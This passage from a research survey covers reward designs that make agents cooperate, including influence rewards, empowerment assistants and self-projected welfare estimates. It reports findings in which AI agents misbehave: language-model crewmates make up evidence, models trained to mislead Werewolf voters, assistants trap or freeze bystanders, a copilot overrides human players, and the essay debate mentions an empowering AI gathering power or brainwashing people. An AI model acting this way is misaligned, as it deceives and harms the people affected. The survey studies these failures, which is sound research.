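In the first experiment, only some agents, the influencers, received the influence reward. They acted before the other agents, and the training program computed their influence reward directly from the other agents' policies. Groups did best with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest. As a control, the researchers trained agents that could see one another's actions but got no influence reward. These did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as the groups with influencers.

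In one successful Cleanup group, the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, while the other agents kept wandering as they waited for apples to grow. A neighbor could therefore tell from the influencer's movement that there was an apple outside the neighbor's field of view, and an agent at the river could tell that none had appeared yet if the influencer stood still. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees.

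The second experiment gave every agent a separate message channel. At each step an agent sent one of a small set of symbols (nine in the best Cleanup setup, seven in Harvest), which the others saw on the next step. The influence reward trained only the choice of symbols, while the task reward trained movement. In Cleanup, messages worked best when the symbols were trained without the task reward. Agents with the influence reward matched their symbols to their own actions more consistently than agents whose messages were trained on the task reward. The influence-rewarded agents had above-average influence on fewer than 10% of steps, which suggests that listeners responded selectively.

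In the third experiment, agents no longer needed access to one another's policies. Each agent trained a neural network to predict the others' next actions from what it could see, and used those predictions to estimate its influence. It received the reward only for influencing agents in view, because its predictions about hidden ones were less reliable. In a control group, training the same network without the influence reward helped somewhat, but agents that received the reward consistently scored higher.

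Jaques and colleagues also built a simple test in which one agent is trapped in a box and another can either open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples. An ordinary learner never opened the box. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps. The agent gave up almost nothing for this apparent rescue, which greatly changed what its neighbor could do. Shutting a free agent in a box would also change its behavior sharply, and the formula would reward that moment of influence too.

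### Why cooperation rose anyway

Agents that receive the influence reward are still tempted to free-ride. When one agent cleans the river, others can still eat the apples that grow as a result, and an agent that eats the last apple in a patch still gets the reward for it. The gains must therefore come from how influence works in these games.

Jaques and colleagues point out that listeners can ignore messages. Because only the task reward trains a listener's movements, it should learn to respond only to messages that help it get apples. A sender that lies loses its influence over time, so sending useful information is the surest way to keep earning the influence reward. They compared 100 training setups and found that agents that were more influenced by messages also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. That correlation could also arise if better-trained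 agents are better at both listening and collecting apples.

The researchers add that the argument depends on repeated encounters, because a liar has less to lose in a single meeting. The argument also applies better to lies than to threats. A listener does better by heeding a credible threat than by ignoring it, so it has reason to keep responding, even though it would be better off without the threat.

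Rewarding influence may also help in Harvest by distracting agents from apples, since restraint benefits the group whatever causes it. Jaques and colleagues had to discard Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer harvester made the group's total reward very high. An influencer that spends time signaling could reduce overharvesting in the same way, without any preference for cooperation.

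Exploration is another possible explanation, particularly in Cleanup, where agents must first discover that cleaning makes apples grow. Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, trained groups of five in which every agent had the influence reward. In Cleanup, these groups did only slightly better than ordinary learners and about as well as agents with a curiosity reward, which they receive for encountering things they predict badly. Agents with a social value orientation did much better. In Harvest, the influence reward made little difference.

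The curiosity reward matched the influence reward, which suggests that much of the benefit may have nothing to do with other agents. But Xiang and colleagues trained for at most a million steps. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) reports that in the original Cleanup experiment, influence reached a score of 200 only after 300 million steps. The study by Xiang and colleagues is therefore good evidence that the influence reward doesn't produce cooperation quickly, but weaker evidence about what it does eventually.

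### Adding the other agent's payoff

Later researchers tried to make the reward distinguish good influence from bad. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, argue that divergence is a poor tool for encouraging cooperation because it measures how much a partner's behavior changes but not in what way. They replaced it with value influence, the effect of an action on the partner's expected future reward:

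VI(i→j) = Q_j(action taken) − average of Q_j over i's possible actions

where Q_j is the total future reward that j can expect. Value influence is positive when i's action helps j and negative when it hurts.

Agents called Reciprocators keep a running balance B, which rises when the partner helps them and falls as they repay the help. The intrinsic reward at each step is B × VI(self→partner). A Reciprocator therefore earns a reward for helping a partner that has helped it, and for hurting one that has hurt it.

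In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two selfish learners scored an average of −1.98 each. When a selfish learner played a Reciprocator instead, it averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator averaged −1.03. Their cooperation was conditional, and in one version of the game it rose and fell. Once the selfish learner became predictable, the reciprocal reward faded and the Reciprocator began to exploit its partner. The partner then defected more often, which strengthened the reciprocal reward and restored cooperation.

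Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, combine the two kinds of influence in a general formula for agent j's reward:

r_j = Σ_k [ w₁·PI(j→k) + w₂·PI(j→k)·r_k + w₃·VI(j→k) ]

PI is influence on the other agent's policy, as in the original reward, and r_k is the reward that the other agent receives. With w₂ = 1 and the other weights at zero, the sender in the earlier example would earn 0.37 for its signal if the partner found an apple worth 1 point and nothing if it found none. But this term also rewards the sender when the partner would have found an apple anyway. The third term avoids that by subtracting the reward the partner could expect without the influence. Kölle and colleagues use the formula mainly to encourage exploration, so r_k includes a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agents given this reward outperformed those without it in a game designed to mislead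 learners with easy rewards.

Much of the recent work avoids social dilemmas by giving the whole team one shared reward. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why a reward for influence must still distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence. For example, a predator can strongly influence a teammate by blocking its route to prey, when getting out of the way would help it. The method predicts teammates' positions several steps after the agent's chosen action and after alternative actions, and measures how much the predictions differ. It multiplies this difference by a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the team is doing better than expected. This improved average final performance over leading earlier methods by 26.9% in a set of simple movement games and by 10.1% in StarCraft battles.

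*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also supplements a shared team reward with a reward for affecting a teammate's next state. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rewards an agent when its action has a larger effect than its average action would on the parts of the environment that respond to actions. Neither paper shows how to handle conflicting interests. If agents in a dilemma weighted influence by their own payoffs instead of the team's, they would also learn to influence others in order to exploit them.

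### Influence through language

The difference between influence and help is easier to see in language models, because people can read their messages. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained small models to play a version of Among Us, in which four crewmates try to identify and vote out one imposter. After each message, the speaker's reward was the change in the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates gave to the real imposter. If a message raised the probability from 0.25 to 0.5 for each of four crewmates, the speaker earned 1. To train imposters, the researchers flipped the sign of the reward, so imposters were rewarded for misleading the group.

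The full method doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from training them to identify the imposter, and the speaking reward added only a little. Crewmates learned to accuse suspects and cite evidence, but they often made the evidence up. Rewarding them for moving others toward the truth did not make them honest, because they received the same reward for a false story as for a true one if it led to the right vote.

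In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded influence that directly harmed the listeners' side. In One Night Werewolf, their models played a character who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes. The reward depended on getting other players to vote for an innocent target the model chose. For the model DeepSeek-7B, votes for the target rose by 28.7% during training and the werewolf side's win rate by 48%. For Qwen3-4B, the increases were only 2.1% and 4.1%.

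Zhang and colleagues measured influence in the game Avalon by having the other players vote before and after seeing the trained model's message. Training increased how often the group's decision matched the model's goal by 10.6% to 21.3% across five models.

Trying to influence others can also hurt an agent's own side. When Zhang and colleagues prompted untrained models playing as villagers in Werewolf to plan how to influence other players, Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21% to 12%. Prompting it to work out the other players' roles as well raised the rate to 34%. Planning influence alone helped most of the other models. The researchers suggest that persuading others without an accurate idea of who the werewolves are can spread mistaken suspicions.

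## Rewarding an agent for widening others' options

Some researchers have rewarded an agent for increasing what someone else can do, rather than for changing what others do, as the influence reward does. This reward doesn't require access to the other's payoffs, as benevolence does, or any knowledge of their goals. A person behind a closed door might want food or fresh air, and opening the door helps either way.

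### Reachable states and empowerment

The simplest version rewards the helper for the number of different states a person can reach within n steps. Suppose someone is in a room of 4 cells, and opening the door adds 8 more within range. The helper earns 4 per step while the door is shut and 12 while it is open. The reward depends heavily on the horizon n, because with n = 1 an open door adds nothing unless the person is already next to it.

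Empowerment also takes into account how well the person can choose between those states. Formally it is a channel capacity, the largest amount of information that can pass from one end of a channel to the other. Here one end is the person's next n actions and the other is the state n steps later:

E(s) = max I(A; S′) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

A is the sequence of actions, S′ is the resulting state, and I is the mutual information from the previous section. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the actions are known. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing action sequences, so empowerment measures what the person could do rather than what they are likely to do.

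If each sequence of actions determines the final cell, H(S′ | A) is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells. Opening the door raises it from ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats to ln 12 ≈ 2.48. But if the floor is so slippery that the person slides to a random cell whatever they do, empowerment is zero even though all 12 cells are still reachable, because the person's actions don't affect where they end up.

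The logarithm also favors people with few options. Eight extra cells add 1.10 nats for someone who had 4, but only 0.08 for someone who had 100.

### Helping without knowing the goal

*AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea in a grid world where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. An assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know which cell the person wants to reach. The paper compared an assistant that maximizes the person's empowerment with one that infers the goal from the person's movements. The table shows the results of 100 trials with the person in the middle of the grid, surrounded by blocks.

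| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference was faster when it worked. But an assistant that was mistaken or uncertain about the goal sometimes put a block on top of it. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both stayed stuck until time ran out.

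Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played with two AI copilots that could override the player's controls. Both copilots earned a reward for landing at the right site, but neither could see where it was. One also earned a small bonus for empowerment. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot that earned the bonus and 17% of the time with the other. The copilot had learned from the bonus to slow and steady the craft, but players did not report feeling significantly more in control.

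Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the bonus was the variance of the lander's final position over 10 random simulated flights. Variance is a crude substitute because it can be higher when fewer positions are reachable. It is 25 if an agent is equally likely to end up at position 0 or 10 on a line, but only 10 if the agent is equally likely to end up at any of the eleven positions from 0 to 10. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

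This approach also needs a simulator to try out the person's possible actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn from observation alone. Its reward is the number of states another agent, the leader, can reach, or the entropy of the leader's future state, which is easier to estimate. They justify this with theoretical work showing that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best action for most goals is the one that keeps more options open.

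In one small grid, the leader could reach an apple only while the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. A helper with a long horizon and enough weight on future rewards learned to stay on the switch. In another grid, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the helper only had to keep out of the way. With a short horizon, it stood in the entrance and blocked the leader, because the leader would have few options in a dead end. The AvE assistant blocked the same corridor at two of the three horizons tested. A helper trained directly on the leader's reward succeeded in both grids.

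For larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues cut the horizon to a single step, which reduces the measure to the entropy of the leader's next action. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader did about as well with a helper trained on this measure as with one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded a leader from pursuers, and the leader was caught less often than with helpers trained on its reward. The researchers suggest this is because the leader's options give the helpers feedback at every step, while captures are rare.

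In both of these games, however, the researchers computed the leader's options directly from its policy instead of estimating them from observation. One-step entropy is also a poor measure of freedom, because it is high whether the leader has several good moves or several equally bad ones.

### Cannell's proposal

Jacob Cannell, who blogs about neuroscience and AI safety, thinks scaling up this experiment is an obvious route to an altruistic AI. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), which develops an idea from his *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he argues that human values are less complicated than they look. No animal can plan its whole life around offspring it will have decades later, so in his view humans evolved drives that approximate empowerment, including curiosity and the desire for status. The main exceptions are sex and the empathy that ties people to family and allies.

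People's ultimate goals differ, but over a long enough horizon most goals require the same things first, such as health, knowledge and wealth. Cannell concludes that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values: "It simply needs to empower us." He also thinks this answers the worry that optimizing a stand-in for what people want eventually goes wrong, because empowerment is the one stand-in that serves almost all long-term goals.

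Cannell's design for an altruistic AI is simple. A selfish AI predicts possible futures, finds itself in them, and steers toward those in which it has the most empowerment. The altruistic AI does the same but finds other agents and maximizes their empowerment. Cannell concludes that both AIs would begin by gathering power and resources, so people would struggle to tell them apart by what they say or do.

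The title includes "almost" because some pleasures, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, use up options without creating new ones. Cannell would have the AI learn these short-term preferences from people.

### Byrnes's objections

In the comments on Cannell's essay, Byrnes doubted that the concept of empowerment would make sense outside familiar cases, since he could not say how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. He also asked what training signal would produce the motivation to empower others. An AI that finds it unpleasant to think about a helpless person might stop caring about them instead of helping them. He suspected that an AI maximizing his empowerment would have him accumulate resources and never spend them, and might brainwash him to make him better at accumulating them.

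Cannell answered that designers would build the objective in, so the AI would not have to learn the concept from examples. They could also match its discount rate to human impatience, which would allow some spending. As for brainwashing, an AI that surpassed humans could create wealth for people more easily than it could turn them into better earners.

Another commenter cited the hovering lander as evidence that maximizing people's options can stop them from doing what they set out to do. Cannell blamed the game's short horizon, arguing that if fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would keep the pilot's options open. The commenter replied that choosing a horizon is hard, because a short one makes the AI myopic and a long one makes it hoard.

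Byrnes (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He now suspects that no definition of manipulation or empowerment will be precise enough to use. He had been looking for one because he worries that an AI driven by sympathy alone might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. A commitment to respecting people's choices could restrain it.

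His reason is that the everyday notion of empowerment assumes an impossible kind of free will, a self whose wants have no causes. People consider themselves empowered when that self gets what it wants, and manipulated when someone else's will caused their actions. But wants always have causes, and even true information can change them. The better an AI can predict how people will respond to what it tells them, the less sense it makes to separate advice from manipulation.

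The mathematical definition doesn't solve this problem. The person with 12 cells to choose from has 2.48 nats of empowerment whether they pick one for their own reasons or because an assistant talked them into it. The maximum also includes actions that the person could take in principle but would never find. Cannell gives the example of a fairly short string of characters that, typed into a computer now, would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The formula counts that money as already within reach. He expects developers to solve such problems anyway, because a selfish AI would also need a realistic measure of its own power.

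Byrnes thinks an AI would learn little about people from its own case. An AI that wants paperclips will resist having its goal changed only because the change would mean fewer paperclips. People are still working out what they want, and they object to manipulation because they care how that process goes. In reply, Cannell conceded that manipulating people could sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term potential, but said every approach to alignment faces this tradeoff, as parents do with children.

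The alignment researcher John Wentworth is more hopeful. He argued in response to Byrnes that a general intelligence has to break problems into parts and somehow keep the part working on one subgoal from taking over the rest. If so, there may be a natural notion of non-manipulation to discover, although he admits he can't say what it is.

### When helping one person traps another

Cannell suggests that an AI could empower humanity as a whole, but he leaves open how it should combine the empowerment of different people. This question mostly did not arise in the experiments, because they studied one helper and one beneficiary. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) notes that later work kept this setup, including a 2024 method by Myers and colleagues that measures people's influence when they follow their own policy instead of the most informative one.

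Yang and colleagues added a bystander to grids where the user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal and earn a reward for reaching it. They don't compete, because neither one's reward depends on the other's and both can stand on the same goal square. The assistant doesn't know either goal, and its reward depends only on the user's options.

In the main grid, the user starts trapped in a corner and the bystander has to pass through a narrow hallway. The assistant learned to push a box that freed the user but blocked the hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside instead. It could also have pulled the box back afterward, but doing so would not have increased its reward.

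Yang and colleagues found the same problem in three other grids. In one, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them. In another, it had no body and could move any box. In the last, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on, probably because a moving bystander can get in the user's way. The assistant significantly disempowered the bystander in every grid under all four rewards tested: an estimate of empowerment, AvE's variance measure, the count of reachable states, and the entropy of the user's future state.

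The researchers generated 110 variants of the main grid with different goals to check whether this depended on where people were heading. The assistant trained on empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which kept the assistant from pushing the box there. This 96% rate may not hold elsewhere, because all 110 variants share one hand-designed layout, and Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment requires a bottleneck like the hallway. Moving the goals is also unlikely to change the behavior of an assistant that ignores them.

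They also prove a simple condition under which the bystander is harmed. Suppose the trained assistant makes η more moves that help the user at the bystander's expense than some reference assistant does. Each of these moves reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least δ, and all other differences between the assistants restore at most ε. The bystander is then worse off whenever ηδ > ε. The proof does little more than add up losses and gains, but it shows that harm can occur even when the two people's goals don't conflict.

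When the assistant could only push boxes, it did less for the user and harmed the bystander about as much. Rewarding it for the sum of both people's empowerment worked much better, which surprised the researchers. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 variants and did not change significantly in the rest.

However, the user earned significantly less than with an assistant that served only the user, while the bystander earned more. In one layout that Yang and colleagues show in detail, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random. Whether the user's loss is a flaw depends on whose interests the assistant should serve. To compute the sum, the assistant must also know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

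## Estimating another agent's welfare from one's own experience

Social rewards based on other agents' payoffs are hard to use outside simulations. As Mohamed and colleagues point out, people cannot see how rewarding an experience is for someone else, and rival carmakers have no reason to let their vehicles report their objectives to one another. The usual solution is self-projection, in which the agent learns what is good or bad for itself and applies that knowledge to another agent's situation. This gives the agent a crude form of cognitive empathy, and a social reward can lead it to act on that empathy.

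### Empathic DQN

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, loosely based an early version on the golden rule. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Empathic DQN trains one such network on the agent's own reward. At each step it also constructs an imaginary state in which the agent and its neighbor have swapped places, and the same network estimates how well the agent would do there. A second network, which chooses the actions, learns a weighted average:

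β·[r + γ·max Q(s′)] + (1 − β)·γ·max Q(s′ with places swapped)

Here r is the agent's reward, s′ is the next state, and the max is over the actions available in s′. The weight β sets how selfish the agent is. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and at β = 0 it pursues only its estimate of the other agent's reward.

In the first test, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns 1 point for each step it keeps working, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. A harmed robot stops working, and a harmed cat leaves the room. The robot learns from its own accidents that being below the cat is dangerous. When it is about to hit the cat from above, swapping their positions in the state puts the robot below, so it estimates that the cat's prospects are poor.

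More selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived more easily, because harming the cat removed the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat.

In the second test, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. The first battery each one collects is worth 1 point to them, and each further one is worth 0.1 less. A robot with three batteries would gain 0.7 from a fourth, while a human with none would gain 1 from a first. The rewards were most equal at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

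The cat and the human moved at random, and Bussmann and colleagues assumed that they shared the robot's rewards. The tests therefore show that a robot can act on the value it projects onto another agent, but not that this value is correct. The researchers also wrote the place-swapping code by hand, and it worked even when the robot could not see the cat. They acknowledge that an agent would have to learn which of its rewards apply to which other agents. Falling is bad for most bodies, for example, but a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall that would not apply to a cat.

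### Self-referenced social preferences

Mohamed and colleagues replaced the swapped state with a learned model of reward. During training, each agent receives the others' observations and actions but only its own reward. It trains a network f_i to predict that reward, then applies the network to another agent, j:

r̂_ij = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j′)

where o_j and o_j′ are what j observes before and after its action a_j. Every observation is centered on the agent that makes it, so an agent that knows what eating an apple looks like from its own position can recognize the same event from j's. Each agent also keeps retraining on its own past rewards, because an agent that only cleans could otherwise forget what apples are worth. The method still assumes a lot, since outside a simulation an agent cannot see through another's eyes either.

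The estimates replace the true payoffs in the usual social terms, and they can enter learning in two places. One is the agent's reward, as in earlier studies. The other is the policy update. Ordinarily, the learning algorithm makes an action more likely if things then went better than the agent expected. In the second method, the agent also scores how much better things went for the others, judged by its own reward model and expectations. A benevolent agent's update then uses

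own score + α·(average of the others' scores)

An inequity-averse agent instead shifts weight from its own score to the score of anyone it is ahead of.

When the estimates enter the reward, they can include a look-ahead term. A reward trace e_ij covers only the past, which is why inequity-averse agents misjudge those that have just cleaned the river. The look-ahead adds V_i, the future reward that agent i would expect if it were in j's position, multiplied by a scaling constant c:

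x_ij = e_ij + c·γ·V_i(o_j′)

Mohamed and colleagues tested five agents in Cleanup, seven in a version of Harvest, and five in Escape Room. In Escape Room, an agent can stay put, pull a lever for a reward of −1, or go to a door. If at least three agents pull the lever on the same step, each agent at the door receives a reward of 10. The highest possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door, but pulling the lever benefits only other agents. The table shows total rewards, averaged over eight training runs.

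| Agents | Escape Room | Cleanup | Cleanup: poorest agent | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No social term | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 |
| Benevolence, estimates in policy update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 |
| Benevolence, estimates in reward | 0.0 | 1,512 | 0 | −1,604 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates in policy update | 0.0 | 590 | 40 | 212 |
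| Inequity aversion, estimates in reward with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 |

In Escape Room, the best agents that estimated others' rewards matched those that saw the true rewards. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents with estimates and look-ahead beat their counterparts with true rewards, and each took about a fifth of the apples. This advantage probably comes from the look-ahead rather than the estimates, because the agents with true rewards had no look-ahead, and adding it doubled the output of the agents with estimates.

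The best place for the welfare estimate depends on the social term. Inequity aversion needs to be in the reward, because shifting weight between scores never penalizes an agent for being ahead. Benevolence is safer in the policy update. It failed in Escape Room when placed in the reward without the look-ahead, because no agent ever got through the door and so the others had no reward to recognize. But averaging over more agents in the policy update dilutes the effect of any one action. Benevolent agents using the policy update reached at least two thirds of the best Escape Room total in groups of up to ten, but earned nothing in groups of twelve.

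Estimating rewards was hardest in Harvest. The reward model there used image features that the agent had learned for choosing actions, and the 50-point fine dominated what the model learned. Benevolent agents collected 416 points with estimated rewards and 657 with true rewards, although a single agent collected about 560 of the 657. A control that only rescaled each agent's own reward reached 302, so part of the improvement over ordinary learners may come from rescaling rather than from considering others. The two large negative totals have 95% confidence intervals more than 9,000 points wide, which suggests that a few runs with many fines account for most of them.

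In Escape Room, the same three agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated past returns, which reduced the gains of agents that had been ahead. Inequity-averse agents came to share the lever in all eight runs, but their total fell to 13.1. Each agent pulled on the first step with a probability of about 0.35, and exactly three of the five did so 18% of the time, as expected if they chose independently. The agents had learned to share the penalty but had no way to agree on whose turn it was to pull.

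The look-ahead caused problems when each agent could see only a 15-by-15 window. The reward estimates remained accurate, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards, and benevolent agents using the policy update still harvested about 1,280 apples in Cleanup. But inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead harvested none, and adding the look-ahead to agents with true rewards cut their harvest from 573 to zero. Each agent was judging the others' prospects from parts of the map whose value it had never learned to estimate, so it reacted to gaps between agents that did not exist.

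All these agents earned the same reward for the same event. In a further test, two of the five Cleanup agents earned 2 points per apple instead of 1, so the other three underestimated how much those two valued apples. Groups that estimated each other's rewards still shared more evenly than groups that saw the true rewards. With benevolence, for example, the poorest agent earned 101 points when agents used estimates and 1 when they saw the true rewards. But no group gave more apples to the agents that valued them more, even when everyone could see the true rewards. The test therefore leaves open whether projection would mislead an agent that tries to respond to these differences. It also varied only how much agents liked apples, not what they liked.

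### Rescuing people from vats

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, object that Empathic DQN assumes that the other agent has a similar task. Their agent instead learns how valuable each situation would be under many randomly generated reward functions, which have nothing to do with its task. It then applies these value functions, Q₁ to Q_N, to the other's situation, and earns an intrinsic reward for improving it:

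R_emp = average over i of [Q_i(s_other, a) − Q_i(s_other, doing nothing)]

Suppose each cell of a grid has a random reward between 0 and 1. Someone stuck in one cell gets 0.5 per step on average, while someone who can reach 12 cells can settle in the best one and get 12/13 ≈ 0.92 on average. Using random goals therefore rewards much the same thing as the reachable-state measures in the previous section. A separate penalty uses the same value functions to discourage actions that worsen the agent's own situation, which serves as a proxy for damage to the environment.

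The test is based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. An agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats, but it gets no reward for freeing the people inside or for sparing empty vats. It can also climb into a vat and get stuck until the episode ends, which teaches it that being trapped is bad. The table shows results from two of the six layouts.

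| Reward | Person in a vat off the direct route: rescued | Empty vat on the direct route: left intact |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0% | 4% |
| Task and damage penalty | 0% | 99.5% |
| Task and empathy term | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 99.8% | 99.2% |

In another layout, the agent with no social term rescued the person 98.7% of the time because the vat was in its way. Empathic DQN also did well when the trapped person was close to the shortest route, and poorly when a rescue required a detour. The full method rescued people in every layout where someone was trapped. It was less reliable at sparing vats, and in one layout with nobody trapped, it still destroyed a third of them on average.

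The grids are tiny, and the other person in them never moves or chooses anything. The empathy term contains no information about what that person wants, so it would also favor smashing a vat that someone had climbed into to sleep.

### Predicting others without valuing them

Having estimated another's welfare, an agent still has to decide how much weight to give it. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated these two steps in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent picks actions that minimize its expected free energy, G. In this model, G is the expected payoff with its sign reversed, sometimes with a bonus for learning about the partner. A single parameter, λ, weights the other against the self:

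G = (1 − λ)·G_self + λ·G_other

This is equivalent to benevolence with w = λ/(1 − λ). The payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, so the benevolence thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 correspond to λ = 0.2 against an agent certain to defect and λ = 0.4 against one certain to cooperate.

The simulated agents chose with some randomness, so cooperation rose gradually as λ increased. When both agents had the same λ, they cooperated with each other in 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3, 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7.

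Some agents also learned to predict their partner from its past moves. Pairs of these agents with λ = 0 never both cooperated in the same round, while pairs with the same prediction ability and λ = 0.6 cooperated in 95% of rounds. Learning about a cooperative partner raised cooperation by at most 5.8 percentage points. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with λ = 0.6 predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, earning 0 per round while the partner earned 5. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ depend on how much the partner seems to care, but have not implemented this.

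These agents read their partner's payoffs from the game's payoff table, so they had to infer what the partner would do but not what it valued.

### Projection error

None of the agents above had to help an agent whose rewards differed from its own. Suppose agent A earns 1 point for getting an apple and nothing for resting, while agent B earns 1 point for each step of rest and nothing for apples. A can bring B an apple, but A loses 0.2 points by doing so and wakes B for one step. A is benevolent with w = 0.5 and estimates B's payoff with a model of its own reward.

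| | A's own payoff | A's estimate of B's payoff | B's actual payoff | A's reward, using the estimate | A's reward, using the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brings an apple | −0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| A leaves B alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A therefore brings an apple on every step, and B never rests. After 100 steps, A estimates that B has 100 points, but B has none. B would have been better off if A had been more selfish. With w = 0.1, a delivery would earn A −0.1, so A would not bring any apples and B could rest.

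More training doesn't help, because A's reward model learns only from A's own rewards. It can predict those perfectly and still be completely wrong about B's.

A could improve its estimate of B's values by observing B's choices. In a common model of choice, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^v, where v is the option's value. If B shared A's values, under which an apple is worth 1 more than rest, it would choose rest over an apple 1/(1 + e) ≈ 27% of the time. If A offers both and B chooses rest nine times out of ten, the best estimate is that rest is worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more to B than an apple. Inferring rewards from behavior in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning.

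But many different rewards can explain the same behavior. Someone who walks from one room to another may like the second room or dislike the first. B's choices also show A only which options B prefers, not how strongly on a scale that A shares. B would choose the same way if its values were half as far apart and it chose half as randomly. So A still wouldn't know how much of its own payoff B's rest is worth.

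*EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) sets the scale of the other agent's rewards by translating that agent's preferences into the learner's own. In the paper's example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice understands another person's pleasure in liquorice by imagining it as chocolate. A neural network alters the other agent's situation until the learner, by its own values, would take the action the other agent took. A penalty keeps the alterations small. A would treat B's rest as an imaginary apple, worth 1 point.

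In one game, the learner and another agent collected pellets of different colors, and only the learner could open a door that blocked the other's way. The network learned to recolor the other's pellets as the learner's own, and the learner usually opened the door even though this lost it 1 point. In two games where the learner could earn points by harming the other, it did so less often than a selfish agent. Every new partner needs its own network, and the method works only if the partner's goals have counterparts among the learner's. If the learner seeks apples and the partner seeks rest, the method also assumes that the partner enjoys rest about as much as the learner enjoys apples, which the partner's choices cannot confirm.

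In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) use an agent's own mind as a first guess about another's, then correct the guess through observation. Their system starts with a copy of a trained agent's networks and adjusts them to predict how a scene will change, with a penalty for straying far from the original. It isn't told in advance which moving object is an agent. In a 15-by-15 grid, a system whose starting networks had learned to collect food observed another agent heading for the lower-left edge while a decoy wandered at random. After 35 episodes, its imitation of the agent performed almost as well as the agent itself. But the two agents had the same architecture, and Kuhn and colleagues have not tested how the method degrades as minds become less alike. Soares worries about AIs that have to understand humans whose minds do not resemble their own.

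Bussmann and colleagues suggest correcting this more directly by letting the other agent signal when something has gone badly for it. If B complained each time A woke it, A could learn that the deliveries were unwelcome without waiting to see what B would choose. A would still have to work out whether B objected to the apple, the noise or the interruption.

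## Robots and simulated bodies built to develop empathy

The agents in the previous section used their own experience to judge how others were doing, but their designers supplied the method and decided how much the result should count. Some roboticists want machines to develop empathy more as children do, through a body and contact with caregivers. A related argument is that a machine can't care about anyone unless its own body can come to harm.

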